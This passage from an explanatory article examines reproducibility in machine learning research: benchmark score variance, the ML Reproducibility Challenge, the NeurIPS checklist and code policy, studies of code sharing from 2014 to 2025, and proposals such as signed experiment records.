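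Deliberate choices can matter more than chance. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, changing the temperature from 1 to 0 cut an agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions, shifted scores on the same set of repairs by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Another model scored between 74% and 80% on a 198-question science test as prompts and temperature varied, a difference within the range of chance. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of work by Anthropic, reports that scores on a coding test differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources.

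Some recent results are more stable. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, shows that almost 90% of scores varied by less than a point across three runs. The largest variation was on a test with only 100 questions. Averaging helps even on very small tests. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 AIME questions, with scores averaged over 32 answers to each question.

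Henderson asked what would happen if the team trained the model again, and repeating the test doesn't show that. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports retraining a language model with the same data and settings but new seeds. The scores moved about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions.

More runs also can't make up for a short test. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem on all five attempts or failed on all five, so further attempts added little information. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 23%, because most of the uncertainty about how a model would do on new problems came from the choice of problems. In the ranking, 12 of the 15 pairs of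 neighbouring models were too close to separate.

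## Did the replication efforts and conference checklists help?

AI papers came with code far more often in 2024 than when Hutson wrote, but there is little evidence that replication challenges or checklists caused the change. Hutson mentioned ReScience, the volunteer challenge, and the NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS), which had begun linking to papers' code from its website.

### From course project to conference track

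The challenge's volunteers, mostly students, tried to reproduce papers submitted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues explain in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) that the organisers chose ICLR because it put submissions online during review, so anyone could read them and question the authors, and because its dates suited university courses. According to the challenge page, each student could get about $50 of cloud computing credit to start with, and up to $1,000 if an instructor asked for more.

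| Challenge | Papers claimed by teams | Institutions | Reports reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 123 | 31 | not available |
| ICLR 2019 | 90 | 35 | 26 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 173 | 73 | 84 |

Pineau and colleagues describe the 173 claims as a 92% increase, but they are comparing against a year with unusually few claims. Compared with 2018, the increase was 41%. About half of the 173 claims led to a reviewed report.

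The challenge's organizers gave no overall success rate because they found that most reports didn't lend themselves to a single score. A rate would also have been hard to interpret, since the volunteers picked the papers. So the challenge did not give AI researchers a replication count like the one psychologists had by 2015. It may still have improved individual papers. According to Packt Hub, which covered a 2018 talk by Joelle Pineau, 80% of authors changed their paper after feedback from the people who had tested it. That figure is second-hand, and a change could be as small as one clarified setting.

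ReScience published selected reports from the 2019 challenges. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) write in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* that the journal appears to have been inactive since 2019, but it published the NeurIPS 2019 reports in May 2020. They also write that Papers with Code, a website launched in 2018 that linked papers across the field to implementations, disappeared in mid-2025, along with many links that outsiders had contributed.

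The challenge lasted longer. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, it moved in 2023 from ReScience to Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a more prestigious journal in the field, and held its own conference at Princeton in 2025. It is now an official track of NeurIPS 2026. The organisers wanted to reward work that is seldom considered novel, and they say a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. That could help with the problem Rougier described to Hutson, that young researchers keep their failures to themselves.

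NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. TMLR must accept a paper before it can enter the track, and the papers do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

### What the 2019 checklist asked

Pineau, who worked at McGill University and Facebook, was one of the researchers behind Henderson's experiments. *Machine Learning Reproducibility*, a set of slides by Pineau and Sinha (2019), reports a survey of 50 reinforcement learning papers from 2018. About 90% gave all the hyperparameters for the new algorithm, but only 60% gave them for the baselines. Only 20% explained how the authors had chosen hyperparameters, and 5% used significance tests. Code was less of a problem, since 55% of the papers linked to it. Hutson's 2018 article reported 6% for an older and broader sample.

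Pineau proposed a reproducibility checklist at NeurIPS in December 2018. For the 2019 conference, authors had to complete it when they submitted a paper and again with the final version. It had 17 items, which authors answered with "yes", "no" or "not applicable":

- **Models and algorithms (3 items):** a clear description, an analysis of complexity, and a link to the source code with its dependencies.
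- **Theory (3 items):** a statement of the result, the assumptions, and a complete proof.
- **Experiments (11 items):** how the authors collected the data, a link to it, any exclusions, and the division into training, validation and test sets; the hyperparameters they considered and how they chose among them; the exact number of runs; how they ran the experiments; the measures, error bars, averages and variation; and the computing infrastructure.

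Several items closely match Henderson's findings. An author who states the number of runs and the spread of the results can't easily pass off one lucky run as typical. But no item directly covered whether authors had tuned the baseline as carefully as their own method, which the 2018 survey suggests was a weakness.

The checklist answers for submitted papers show how far habits still had to change. Authors said they had clearly defined their measures in 87% of submissions, but they reported including error bars in only 49% and said error bars did not apply in 36%. Only about 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. Even if error bars were marked as not applicable for all of these, more than a quarter of all submissions were mainly empirical papers with the same answer.

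NeurIPS also introduced a policy in 2019 that accepted papers testing a new algorithm should come with code, but it did not enforce this. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019.

The apparent effect is large, but the comparison has three problems. The checklist and the code policy arrived together, so nobody can separate their effects. Researchers with 2018 papers had already completed a trial version of the checklist when they submitted their final manuscripts, so 2018 was not a clean baseline. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) reached 67% in 2019 with a policy that encouraged code.

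The figures are also weak evidence of what the code contained. The policy allowed authors to submit a fresh implementation instead of the program that had produced the results, or code that could not run because it depended on private data or special hardware. About 40% of authors said at submission that they had provided code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of their papers.

About a third of reviewers (34%) found the checklist answers useful. Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, looked at it in 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315. Papers with code received higher scores, but better papers may be more likely to come with code. Pineau and colleagues say they had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers.

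### Eleven years of papers

Coakley and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on what happened next. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read 56,800 papers published from 2014 to 2024 at AAAI, IJCAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. For each of the 52,328 empirical papers, the model answered yes or no to seven items and quoted the text supporting each answer.

| Share of empirical papers | 2014 | 2024 |
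|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open data | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |

The team checked the model against 160 randomly chosen papers that they labelled by hand. The error rates they report imply that the model found open code in 81 of these papers, while the team found it in 74. If the model overcounted by the same proportion in 2024, the 69% would be about 63%, and the trend would still hold.

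The 13% for 2014 is not directly comparable with the 6% or 8% from the 2018 survey, because most of the 2014 papers in the new study came from NeurIPS and ICML, which the survey did not cover. The survey also checked that links worked, while Coakley and colleagues counted any stated link. When they relabelled the survey's papers under the new rule, they found 29 of 325 with code, or 8.9%, against 26 before. The rule therefore accounts for only about one percentage point of the difference, and the choice of conferences probably accounts for more.

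### How reproducible were the 2024 papers?

Coakley and colleagues estimate that 64% of the empirical papers from 2024 are reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. They did not rerun any of them. They took two success rates from the earlier replication study, 86% for papers with code and data and 33% for papers with data alone, and multiplied each by the share of papers in that category:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64

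(It is a coincidence that the answer equals the share of papers with both code and data.) The shares come from tens of thousands of papers, but the success rates come from 22 attempts, six successes out of seven and five out of 15. Small changes to those counts move the result a long way:

- With five successes out of seven instead of six, the estimate falls to 55%.
- Counting only full reproductions (five of seven and one of 15) gives 48%.
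- Using the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals for both rates gives about 35%, and using the upper ends gives about 78%.

The calculation also assigns a success rate of zero to papers without open data, because the earlier study had no figure for them. Their share of all papers fell from 32% to 9%, which raises the estimate by itself. Among papers with open data, the estimate rises from about 42% to 70%.

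The estimate also assumes that a 2024 paper with code is as easy to reproduce as one of the 22 papers, which date from 2012 to 2016. No confidence interval accounts for that assumption. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is highly uncertain. It is best read as a summary of how much authors' sharing has increased, although it looks like a success rate.

### Did the checklists cause the rise?

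AAAI and IJCAI introduced checklists in 2021, and ICLR invited authors to add a reproducibility statement in 2022. Coakley and colleagues date ICML's checklist to 2023, although Pineau and colleagues say ICML had already adapted their checklist in 2020.

To test the checklists, Coakley and colleagues fitted one straight line to each item's rate before a conference's checklist and another to the rate afterwards, then checked whether the second line was steeper. It was steeper in 15 of the 35 comparisons (seven items at five conferences). If each comparison were a coin toss, 15 or more would come out steeper 84% of the time (p = 0.84), so there is no sign of a general effect.

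Nine of the 35 comparisons concern items that the conference's checklist did not ask about. Excluding them still doesn't show that the checklists helped, since growth sped up in only 12 of the other 26.

But the test could easily miss a real effect, for several reasons:

- **Jumps.** If code sharing leapt in the year of the checklist and then grew at its old pace, the two slopes would match. At NeurIPS they nearly do, at 5.0 points a year before and 4.9 after, yet Pineau and colleagues reported a jump of more than 24 points between 2018 and 2019.
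- **Ceilings.** A rate that is already near 100% can't keep climbing at its old speed. Open data had reached 91% by 2024.
- **Short periods.** For ICML, the "after" line rests on only two years.
- **No comparison group.** Researchers submit to several of these conferences. If the NeurIPS checklist changed their habits in 2019, the change would show up elsewhere as growth *before* the other checklists arrived.

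NeurIPS is the most favourable case for checklists, with growth speeding up for five of the seven items. The share of papers that specified their hardware had been rising by 0.8 points a year and then rose by 11.7. Authors can add this detail in a sentence, so a checklist should affect this kind of item most. Growth in hardware reporting also sped up at the other four conferences, though much less. These included ICLR, whose guideline did not ask for hardware details, so some of the change probably had other causes.

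The best-supported claim is that the checklists can't have started the growth in code sharing, which was already rising by about four percentage points a year across the five conferences before 2019. It is still unclear whether they helped sustain it.

### Code sharing in 2025

More recent evidence is less encouraging. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. Their standard was stricter than that of Coakley and colleagues. Their software followed each link, tried to download the repository and used a language model to check whether it contained any code. About 49% of the 2024 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS met this standard. The gap between that and 69% partly reflects the different mix of papers, but it also suggests that many stated links don't lead to usable code.

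Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences, but their counts support a narrower claim. The table shows the share of accepted papers for 2025 and for each conference's previous edition (2023 for ICCV, 2024 for the rest).

| Conference | Any code | Training code |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46.2% → 44.1% | 43.2% → 38.7% |
| ICCV | 47.9% → 41.0% | 46.0% → 35.0% |
| ICLR | 52.2% → 51.3% | 48.6% → 45.2% |
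| ICML | 43.7% → 44.5% | 40.2% → 39.4% |
| NeurIPS | 50.9% → 49.3% | 47.1% → 36.4% |

The share of papers with any code barely moved at ICLR and rose slightly at ICML. The share with training code fell everywhere, which matters more for the problems in Hutson's article. With a trained model and the code to test it, another team can check the reported score but not whether the training would work again.

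Some of the fall may be temporary, because authors often release code months after a conference and the 2025 papers had had the least time. The NeurIPS figure, the steepest one-year drop, is also the least reliable. The software failed to download 41% of the links it had identified as code at NeurIPS in 2025, up from 25% the year before, which may mean that it was misidentifying more links. Still, a fall in training code at five conferences is a reason not to assume that the growth up to 2024 has continued.

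### Checking results as well as promises

A more basic objection is that a checklist records only what authors say they did. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, point out that someone who invented their results could tick "yes" for every item. They also cite a study of nearly 750 machine learning papers at four security conferences, which found that having committees check code and data did not make them significantly more likely to be available or to work.

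Keita and Homan want conferences to require a signed record of each experiment:

1. A separate program watches the experiment run, without altering it or reading the dataset.
2. It records digital fingerprints of the code, settings and printed output, along with the reported scores and how hard the processors worked.
3. An independent service signs the record with a key that the authors don't have.
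4. Anyone can then check the signature, which fails if someone has changed even one character.

The service would also log every run made under the program, including failed ones. That would address Ke's complaint about lucky runs, as long as authors did not do their trial runs elsewhere. The record would not show that the experiment was sound. A program that trains on its own test data would get a valid signature, and so would one that does a lot of pointless computation and then prints scores its author chose. Keita and Homan built the tool they describe, K-Veritas, so they have a stake in the idea.

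Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a lighter process, in which authors would submit the logs their software already produces during training and reviewers would compare these with the paper. In a later stage, authors would also submit their system's raw outputs and the code that scores them, and a reviewer would recalculate the results. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one.

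This would catch copying errors, miscalculated scores and some cases where authors picked the best of several training attempts. It would also work for companies that refuse to release their training code. But the authors control both the logs and the outputs, so a determined cheat could forge them. The problems Hutson reported mostly involved omissions and luck, so the lighter proposal seems more worth the effort, though catching fraud would require something closer to the signed record.

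López-Moreno and colleagues propose that journals and conference proceedings award badges after publication, one when outsiders confirm a result with the authors' code and another when outsiders confirm it with their own code. Only this one of the three proposals involves repeating the work. But partial attempts would not earn a badge, so researchers would still have less reason to write up the mixed results that the NeurIPS track invites.

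### What companies leave out

All these figures describe published papers. Coakley and colleagues found no overall difference between papers with an industry author and purely academic ones. Industry papers had the higher rate in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, and the industry rate has mostly been higher since 2018. This seems to contradict the idea that companies are secretive.

However, the share of papers with an industry author has declined since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products, and that the papers they still submit are essentially academic research.

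If so, secrecy can make the conference figures look better. Suppose 69 of 100 papers come with code, and companies wrote ten of the other 31. If those companies stop publishing, the rate rises from 69% to 77% (69 of 90), even though nobody has shared more code.
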